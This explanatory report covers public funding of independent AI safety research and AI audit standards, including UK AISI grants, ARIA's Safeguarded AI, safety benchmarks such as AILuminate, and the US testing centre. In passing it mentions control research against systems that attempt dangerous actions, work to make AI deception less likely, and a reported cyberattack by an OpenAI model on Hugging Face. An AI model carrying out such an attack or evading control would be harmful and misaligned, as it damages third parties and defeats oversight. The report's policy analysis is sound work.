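# Public funding of independent AI safety research and the making of technical standards for AI audit and interoperability

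## Why safety research and technical standards need outside money and agreed rules

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. The companies that build the systems, usually called developers, do a large share of this research. Independent safety research is done by people who are neither employed nor directed by the developer of the system they study. They work in places such as university groups, nonprofit laboratories and government institutes. These researchers need funding, and in several countries the state pays some of them.

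A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or formats agreed by a recognised body or by the parties that use it. Paper sizes and plug shapes, for example, follow standards. AI standards cover how to test a model, how a company should manage risk, and how one system passes messages to another. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. It needs both research, to develop methods of measurement, and standards, to provide criteria that the audited company did not write alone.

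### The case for outside money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for detecting deception in a language model nearly fits this definition. Suppose such a method costs £10 million to develop and is worth £4 million to each of five developers. It is worth £20 million to them in total, but no company would pay for it alone, and each does best if a rival pays.

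*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Exploratory safety research has large spillovers (benefits to people who did not pay for it) and fixed, upfront costs, so the paper concludes that companies probably supply too little of it and that public grants remain "essential". It also considers mandatory insurance, which could push insurers or the AI companies themselves to fund research jointly. The shortfall is inferred from how research generally works, and nobody has measured it. The paper says it is unclear what mix of exploratory and incremental work safety will need. Incremental work on a company's own product has a much weaker claim on public money.

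*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the accepted view in law and economics that market forces push companies to make their products safe. This pressure weakens when buyers cannot find out how often a product fails, or when the company misjudges the danger. It also does not account for harm to people who never bought the product. For example, the buyer of a chatbot can hardly measure how often it would help a stranger plan an attack, and the victims of that attack may not be customers.

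A formal model gives a more mixed picture. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The firms then bargain over the access fee, add their own safety training, and compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the added cost from imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that added cost. The provider's spending lowers costs for every firm, but the provider receives only part of the gain through bargaining, so it may spend too little. The competing firms generally spend more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with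 lower costs gains at its rivals' expense.

So competition can help, but Tsoy's result covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety means training that improves a particular product. Markets have a harder time producing research that any rival could read and copy.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that a company can mislead the public without falsifying anything, by publishing true findings about a product's benefits or about repairs that worked and withholding the rest. Outsiders can hardly tell without seeing internal records. The paper cites the tobacco industry, whose published research was much more favourable than independent work. This precedent shows that AI developers have an opportunity and a motive to publish selectively, but not how often they do so. *AI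 Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety disclosures of leading developers and found that they rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. Their methods were not standardised, and they often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

### What developers have that outsiders lack

There is also a good case for developers doing safety research themselves, since they have the models, the training records and the staff who know about recent failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo's work is testing models and it wants deeper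 access, so it has an interest in the argument, but the limitation is real because testers cannot study a version they have never seen.

Developers also produce influential safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined work from 2020 to March 2025 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for safety and reliability research than the leading academic institutions. Citations measure attention and don't show which studies a company left unpublished. The same paper found that the companies' influence came mostly from work on aligning and testing models before deployment, and less from work on harms that appear only once a hospital or an employer uses the system.

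Developers also have reasons other than charity to accept outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says it can help a developer find faults before they become expensive incidents, win over hesitant customers, and have evidence ready for a court. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access like that of an employee, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

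On balance, outside money is still justified, but on narrower grounds than its supporters sometimes claim. Developers will pay for a good deal of safety work, but they have the least reason to pay for results that help everyone equally or results that embarrass them. Public money can fund this work, but a grant does not give researchers access to a developer's systems, and a well-funded researcher without access may learn less than a modestly funded one working inside the company.

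### Four kinds of standard

AI standards serve four purposes. Some define terms. For example, the assessment standard behind AILuminate, a chatbot safety test run by the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, defines twelve categories of hazard so that two testers who report on "privacy" mean the same thing. Other standards set test methods. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are drafting ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 on how to assess systems that generate text in response to prompts.

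A standard can also set requirements, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for how an organisation manages its AI work. It covers procedures and governance but, as MLCommons (2026) notes, does not specify the measurements that would show a model's risk to be acceptable. Finally, standards define formats and protocols that let systems from different makers work together. For example, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, defines the format of the messages an AI application uses to request data or actions from other software.

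Most standards are voluntary, and companies follow them because customers ask or because it makes the work easier. Others have a role in law. The European Commission has asked European standards bodies to write standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the EU cites one of these in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The two kinds of standard aren't interchangeable. The Commission asked for a new standard because, in its view, ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the quality management system the Act requires. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects that companies will probably adopt both, using the ISO certificate as a commercial credential, and that small vendors may struggle with the cost.

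### Audits, evaluations and certificates

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or prospective customer checks its supplier. In a third-party audit, someone with no stake in either side does the checking. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a company's statements about its own system may be based on excellent access but lack credibility, while outsiders may have no conflicts of interest but too little access to judge the risk.

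A third party's independence depends on the terms on which it works. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators who work inside them, that evaluators keep full editorial control, and that no payment depend on what they find. In practice, the leading developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

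Agreements for outside review can give the reviewer some independence while leaving the company some control. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, November 2026) sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce controls its own report and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

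Transluce is one of four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was far narrower than OpenAI had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, which is nearly right. AI Evaluator Forum publishes one, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions, but no rule obliges developers to accept it.

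Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028. California's scheme lets organisations earn official recognition as verifiers, but developers do not have to use them.

People often confuse evaluations, audits and certificates. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a judgement against criteria, which may draw on evaluations, documents and interviews. A certificate is a certifier's formal statement that something met stated requirements. KPMG (2026), the audit and advisory firm, obtained a certificate for one of its own AI products under a scheme called AIUC-1, after more than 900 technical tests. Those tests were evaluations, and the certificate reduces their results to a single statement that the product met the scheme's requirements.

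Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use of the system that the evaluator examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

### From a research method to an audit

Research becomes an audit in four steps: researchers devise a way to measure something, somebody tries it on real systems, a standards body writes it down, and auditors apply it. AILuminate is a useful example because its makers have made some progress on all four. They measure how often a chatbot gives a dangerous or otherwise unacceptable answer when a user asks for one.

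*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives a chatbot prompts in twelve hazard categories, which range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical advice. The team trained several language models to judge whether each answer breaks the written guidelines, and people check a small percentage of those judgements. The chatbot then receives a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Volunteers, many from companies such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA, led the eight strands of the work with support from MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation. When the two organisations began to collaborate, MLCommons (2024) stated that the foundation belonged wholly to a Singapore public agency, so a state body backed part of the work from early on.

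Governments can also fund this first step through grants. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI behave as intended, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers. It also matters who pays. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

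MLCommons ran more than 24,000 prompts in the trial, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). It keeps one set of prompts hidden and gives developers another for practice. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the consortium chose the vendors of greatest public interest and agreed with them on which models to test, and that sponsors could opt to appear in the public results. Sponsorship is a sensible way to pay for a trial, but it gives the companies under test some say in who appears.

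Even a good safety test needs a written method, because its results can depend heavily on how answers are scored. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five other safety tests into their prompts and their scorers, meaning the judging model together with its instructions and threshold. They collected answers from 13 open models and scored every answer with all five scorers. On the prompts from one test, ForbiddenQuestions, the test's own scorer rated about 97% of answers unsafe, while the scorer from another test, JailbreakBench, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever scorer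 was used, but those in the middle did not, and one model tuned for finance ranged over nine places. A rule requiring tests for dangerous answers therefore settles very little unless it also specifies the scoring.

Standards bodies are responsible for fixing such things. MLCommons says that two international standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, already cite its tests as examples, and that it is contributing to 42119-8. The *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, says that work on 42119-8 began in September 2025. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as a Singaporean proposal that builds on the government's own testing toolkit and on trials with real applications. ISO lists the document as under development, with a draft available. It covers red teaming, in which testers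 act as attackers, and guidance on interpreting results. Governments and the experts' employers pay for this work. The European Commission says that one EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts.

The last step has started before the third is complete. In February 2026 MLCommons announced an assurance programme whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to offer developers official test runs and turn the results into a risk label that non-specialists can read. It suggests that firms buying AI use the label when they vet suppliers, which is a second-party check. A third-party auditor could use the same figures as evidence. The developer that orders a test would probably pay for it, and Google and Microsoft would be backing a programme that could grade their own models. Buyers should know this and what a grade covers. Version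 1.0 tests single exchanges in English, so a chatbot could earn a good grade and still give unsafe answers later in a long conversation.

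## How the United Kingdom funds safety research

The British government pays for AI safety research in three ways, which differ mainly in who decides what to study. It employs researchers in its own laboratory, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It runs open competitions for grants. It also funds the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where a programme director chooses a technical direction and finds teams to pursue it.

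### Government researchers

The government founded the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They track AI development, test models for dangers to national security and public safety, and work on remedies, including alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and control, which means preventing damage even from a system that tries to cause it. The staff also brief policymakers and share findings with allied governments.

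In October 2026 the Chancellor promised the institute an additional £120 million for research, testing and the development of technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money would cover, although it promised £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs in the same package. The institute's annual spending therefore can't be calculated from the £120 million figure. The sum is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, the largest of the institute's three grant schemes.

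A permanent staff is well suited to repeated measurements. UK AISI has tracked how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones at cyberattack and defence. Through most of 2025, it estimated the gap at six to ten months. It later found that two newer open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. A university group could run such a comparison once, but a one-year grant would end before the trend became visible. The institute also says it has priority access to leading models, and few outside researchers could get such access.

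Government researchers can also reach ministers quickly, probably faster than a university grant holder could. UK AISI's directors set out their concerns about the pace of AI development in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The Prime Minister read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors had written that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham then announced four principles, one of which was that independent experts should check how developers manage risk. He also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so the letter was one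 influence among several.

The institute's weak point is that it has no guaranteed access to developers' models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's research but pointed out that it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers do not have to show it a model before release or tell it about incidents, and they can carry on even if it judges a model less safe than they do. UK AISI's staff are independent of developers, but developers can still limit what the staff study. The committee also worried about whether UK AISI can recruit and keep the specialists it depends on. The institute's staff answer to ministers, who can redirect a government laboratory far more easily than a university department.

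### The Alignment Project, from agenda to award

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund researchers outside the institute. According to its *Our priority research areas*, projects should find ways either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when the systems attempt them, or to design systems that don't attempt them. These problems are broad, and applicants could choose their own methods. The institute also invited people who had never worked on the subject to apply.

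The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed universities, registered nonprofits and companies in any country to apply, though companies faced extra terms. Most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million. Applicants began with an expression of interest, which allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also listed up to five pieces of relevant earlier work.

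The institute judged these proposals on five criteria: relevance to the agenda, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and budget were likely to deliver. To count as innovative, a project had to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. That requirement is a sensible way to look for new ideas, but it probably disadvantages researchers who want to repeat somebody else's safety test on newer models or check whether two tests agree. Auditors need this kind of work, which developers have little reason to pay for.

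Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If the more than 800 applicants used their full word allowance, assessors had about a million words to read in that week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a "research sponsor", an adviser assigned by the institute. A separate panel judged the full proposals so that sponsors did not mark those they had helped to write. Each of the project's funders could also score proposals by its own criteria before the final decisions, so the companies among them may have had a say in what they paid for.

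Applicants were due to hear the outcome in November. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, though successful applicants may have heard earlier.

### What the first round's figures mean

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the funded projects came from eight countries.

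The success rate was therefore at most 60/800, or 7.5%. About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those shortlisted won a grant. This design was fairly considerate because most unsuccessful applicants had written only about 1,200 words, and only 41 had spent weeks on a full proposal. The institute had invited newcomers to apply and has not said how many of the rejected proposals it would have funded with more money, so the low overall rate does not show that it turned away hundreds of good projects.

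Total funding was £27 million, or £450,000 per project, but that average is rough. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described the £27 million as "available", while by August its overview page, *The Alignment Project*, listed over £27 million as awarded to over 60 projects. The total may also include up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. If it does, and if all the credits went to these projects, the average cash grant was closer to £370,000.

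Sixteen organisations back the project. The table shows when each joined and the size of its contribution where the funders have published one.

| Kind of funder | Joined in July 2025 | Joined in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AISI; UK Research and Innovation; ARIA; Canadian AI Safety Institute (up to $1 million) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | AWS (up to £5 million in computing credits); Anthropic | OpenAI (£5.6 million); Microsoft |
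| Research organisations, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR); Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

The Canadian money goes through CIFAR and supports only Canadian research. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total. The fund grew by £12 million between its launch and February 2026, and about £6.4 million of that came from Microsoft and any other contributors besides OpenAI. These figures don't show how much came from British taxpayers, so it is unclear how far the project is publicly funded. There is also the question of whether money from AI companies compromises the research.

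Even the original £15 million, about $20 million at the time, was a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder. The $12 million covered one year, but the British grants may pay for work over a longer period.

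### What the grants pay for

The grants have drawn in researchers from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties behave well. Among other topics, they are studying what happens when designers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce good models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible models they will get. The two are testing an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution, and want to know whether this lets researchers steer training away from simpler, misaligned solutions.

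Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for its Scientist AI system. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope of making deception less likely. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Under the institute's guidance, the panel and the funders choose which projects to fund and the advisory board has no part in the decision, so his seat need not have affected the award. In a small field the best-qualified advisers will often have ties to applicants, so a public record of who recused themselves from which decisions would help.

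Successful applicants sign a funding agreement and receive their money monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. The institute considers payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. This protects the public from paying for work that never happens, but grantees must cover salaries before the money arrives, which is easier for a university than for a new nonprofit with three employees.

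Each grantee submits a final report, and the project team checks whether the work achieved the agreed outcomes. The guidance does not commit the institute to publishing those reports, although assessors considered how applicants planned to share their findings. As of August 2026, the institute's overview page for the project listed the sums and the number of projects but no findings. This is unsurprising six months after the awards, but the case for the Alignment Project still depends on the quality of its selection rather than on results.

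The project's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The first round may have used up the money, since £27 million was available in February and the same amount was later awarded. Researchers who had improved rejected proposals in the hope of reapplying had no second round to enter. Universities will also hesitate to create permanent posts based on a fund that has opened only once.

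### Computing for outside researchers

Experiments on large AI models need more computing power than most university departments can afford. To address this, the Alignment Project offers grantees AWS credits, which they use to rent computers over the internet. It can also offer API credits, which pay for queries to a company's model. Researchers can use these queries to study how a model answers, but usually not to examine its internal workings or its training.

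A private company provides most of the computing that comes with Britain's main alignment grants. The country also has public supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, but the Alignment Project's guidance does not offer grantees time on them. Safety researchers who want to use one would have to apply separately and compete with other scientists.

The government has made a similar bargain on a larger scale. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. Credits cost a company less than their list price because it is giving away its own product. They are still useful to researchers, but can be spent only on the donor's products. A group that has built its experiments around one company's models may also find it hard to switch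 to another's.

### Two smaller competitions

UK AISI has run two other grant schemes, both with awards of up to £200,000. The Systemic AI Safety Grants focus more on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, transport and financial markets, than on the models themselves. A typical concern would be that many banks come to depend on the same system and all fail together. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 funded projects, so the scheme cost at most £4 million. The grants lasted 12 months, and C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a Cambridge data science centre, mentions computing resources where needed and plans for larger awards later. Researchers from any field could apply. According to Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, the lead applicant had to be in the UK but could have partners abroad.

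This scheme fills a gap, since developers' own research has had less influence on the study of harms that appear after release. But twelve months is a short time to study a hospital, and may be enough to show that a problem exists but not to follow its effects on patients.

The government launched the £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, as Turner reported in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* set a minimum award of £50,000, so the money could pay for between 25 and 100 projects. Researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. The science department, DSIT (2025), promised to prioritise ideas that would not go ahead without the grant.

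This test is right for public money in principle, since there is little point in paying for research that a company or charity would have funded anyway, but it is hard to apply. Every applicant has a reason to say that no other funder is interested, and assessors can rarely check. They could ask for evidence of earlier rejections, but that would favour projects that other funders thought were poor.

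The Challenge Fund also shows how long grants can take. DSIT said in March 2025 that it would name the winners within 12 weeks. A later notice from the AI Security Institute (2025) listed a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a contract start date of 1 April 2026. Under that schedule, an applicant who proposed in July to study the newest model would have started work about eight months later, when developers had probably replaced it. Such a delay often makes tests of a particular model outdated, though research on general methods can still be useful.

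### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA has put £59 million into one programme, Safeguarded AI, according to its *Funded projects*. That is more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The programme is a bet on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Such a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those that ordinary testing did not try.

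In this method, researchers first build a "world model", a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system will operate, including what they are unsure about. They then write a specification of what counts as safe. Finally, they produce a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently, showing that the decision-making system meets the specification within that world model. For an electricity grid, the world model might describe how demand and equipment failures vary, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout.

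The proof covers only what the world model describes, so if the grid's designers forgot about a type of failure, the certificate offers no protection against it. ARIA's theory teams try to reduce this danger by over-approximating, which means describing a wider range of events than can really occur, so that anything proved about the model also holds in reality. This is easier for a grid than for a chatbot, because nobody has a good mathematical description of everything a user might do with an answer.

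ARIA asked the theory teams to define the mathematical languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write all these pieces. Other teams build the software platform, study how to fit the tools into society, or work on applications. The theory projects come from universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa and from independent researchers. Several use category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Such work might have done poorly in the Alignment Project's competition, where applicants had to show tangible outputs and a route to practical use. A programme director can fund it because the programme's overall plan needs it.

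The programme seems to have changed direction since ARIA recruited those teams. Under their brief, others would later verify "Safeguarded AI" systems against the specifications. ARIA now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to model and verify critical software and the machinery it controls, whereas the earlier plan was mainly to examine AI itself. The funding call now open is for cybersecurity. Of the first 18 theory projects on ARIA's list, 11 are active and seven are closed, though some of those seven may have finished on schedule.

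One of the main attractions of this way of spending is that a director who sees a better use for the money can redirect it without waiting for a new competition. The drawback is that the work of teams who joined for the earlier goal may matter less. The change also affects what the £59 million buys for AI safety. Software with proven properties would be harder for an attacker to break into, even with the help of AI, but it would not show an auditor whether a particular language model is likely to deceive its users.

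ARIA's independence has also come into question. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, who had accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep his post. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand and how it would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA learns from the projects it funds. The letter is not evidence that Clifford influenced any award. But a few people at ARIA make large decisions, so it depends more than an open competition does on public trust in its leaders.

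### Which method suits which research

Nobody has compared the three methods by discoveries per pound, and the published figures are not enough to do so, because the sums cover different periods, the Alignment Project includes private money, and many of the projects are still running. The evidence does support a view about which research each method suits.

Government staff are the best choice for testing new models and advising ministers, because both need speed and regular contact with developers. Grants are better when the government doesn't know where a good answer will come from. UK AISI probably wouldn't have hired two economists to study how AI systems should forget, and ARIA probably wouldn't have planned a programme around it. A directed programme makes most sense when many pieces have to fit together, as with ARIA's languages, platform and certificates, and when someone accepts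 that the whole idea may fail.

None of this spending solves the problem of access for outside researchers. The Alignment Project's terms do not extend the institute's priority access to grantees, so grantees who want to check a developer's safety claims must negotiate access with the developer on their own. UK AISI could seek access for grantees in its own agreements with companies, but the companies cooperate voluntarily and could refuse.

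## How other governments fund safety research

Other governments fund AI safety research much as Britain does, by employing researchers, awarding grants and buying research under contract. Their dedicated safety budgets are mostly smaller than Britain's, and it is often hard to tell how much of a general AI budget goes to safety. The United States matters most because it is home to most leading developers. It spends heavily on AI research, but its main testing body has a small budget and no secure legal basis.

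### The US government's testing centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, as MeriTalk reports. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the president had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is therefore now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills and budgets that decide its future were written for US CAISI.

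US CAISI mainly tests models itself or with partner companies, and has no grant scheme like UK AISI's. Scale AI recently built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, under a joint research agreement with CAISI, which chose chemistry as the subject. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and facilities but not money, so Scale presumably paid its own costs.

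According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on the benchmark's questions. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. This suggests that teaching a model to recognise a dangerous question may not be enough to make it refuse.

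Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes the questions hard for outsiders to check. Scale also has its own interests. It sells testing services to governments, and the AI developer Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. The government's involvement makes the test more credible, but the test would be more credible still if the centre published its own analysis of the results.

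### Ten million dollars a year

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of this was for US CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which quotes the statement that accompanied the spending law. NIST's own figure for CAISI's current funding is slightly higher, at $11.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

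The centre had also received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which would be roughly $80 million. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, whereas UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

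Salaries make recruitment difficult. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told a House hearing in July 2026 that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. He agreed that the centre could use more resources, and he wants specialists to join for limited "tours of duty". Short postings would bring in current knowledge, but many testers would expect to return to the industry they were testing, so the centre would need rules about what work they could take next.

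Three main proposals would increase the budget. The administration asked for $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the figure should be closer to $100 million. He told the July hearing that the need had become more urgent after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of these figures is based on a published estimate of what adequate testing would cost, and Obernolte has acknowledged that nobody yet knows the exact amount. In November 2026, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

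Although the centre would gain $17 million, the administration's request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about $115 million. Gates and Szakal show that this funding would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and to slightly less under the House's version. NIST says it would protect AI from the cuts, but a testing centre draws on its agency's wider knowledge of measurement, so the extra $17 million might buy less than it seems to.

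The $28 million is also meant to speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad, so not all of it would go to safety. NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the centre's official tasks. The centre also works on standards for AI agents, under an initiative announced in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. A body can honestly promote an industry and test its products, but an unfavourable test result may be awkward for the staff responsible for promotion.

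### A centre without a law behind it

Congress funds US CAISI but, FedScoop reports, has not formally authorised it. An authorising law establishes a body, sets out its duties and may limit how much Congress can give it. A separate appropriation provides the money each year. Without such a law to protect the centre, the executive branch can rename it, change its mission or move its staff without asking Congress.

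Obernolte's bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give the centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed raising the authorised sum to $100 million and removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because the right numbers were still unclear. The committee accepted amendments that added standards for AI agents and research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers.

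Even if the bill becomes law, the centre will receive the $20 million only if Congress appropriates it. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Events in 2026 showed how much the lack of a law matters. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director to jointly manage the centre, and that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a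 White House office.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. More influence is plausible, but OSTP has little money to offer because its entire budget is $8.0 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

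The centre has stopped publishing its test results, which is a serious loss whatever the reason. Its website still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, so the change is fairly recent. Officials can use unpublished tests to protect the country, and some findings about weapons should stay secret. But other researchers can't build on unpublished tests, and customers can't use them to compare products.

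### Grants from the National Science Foundation

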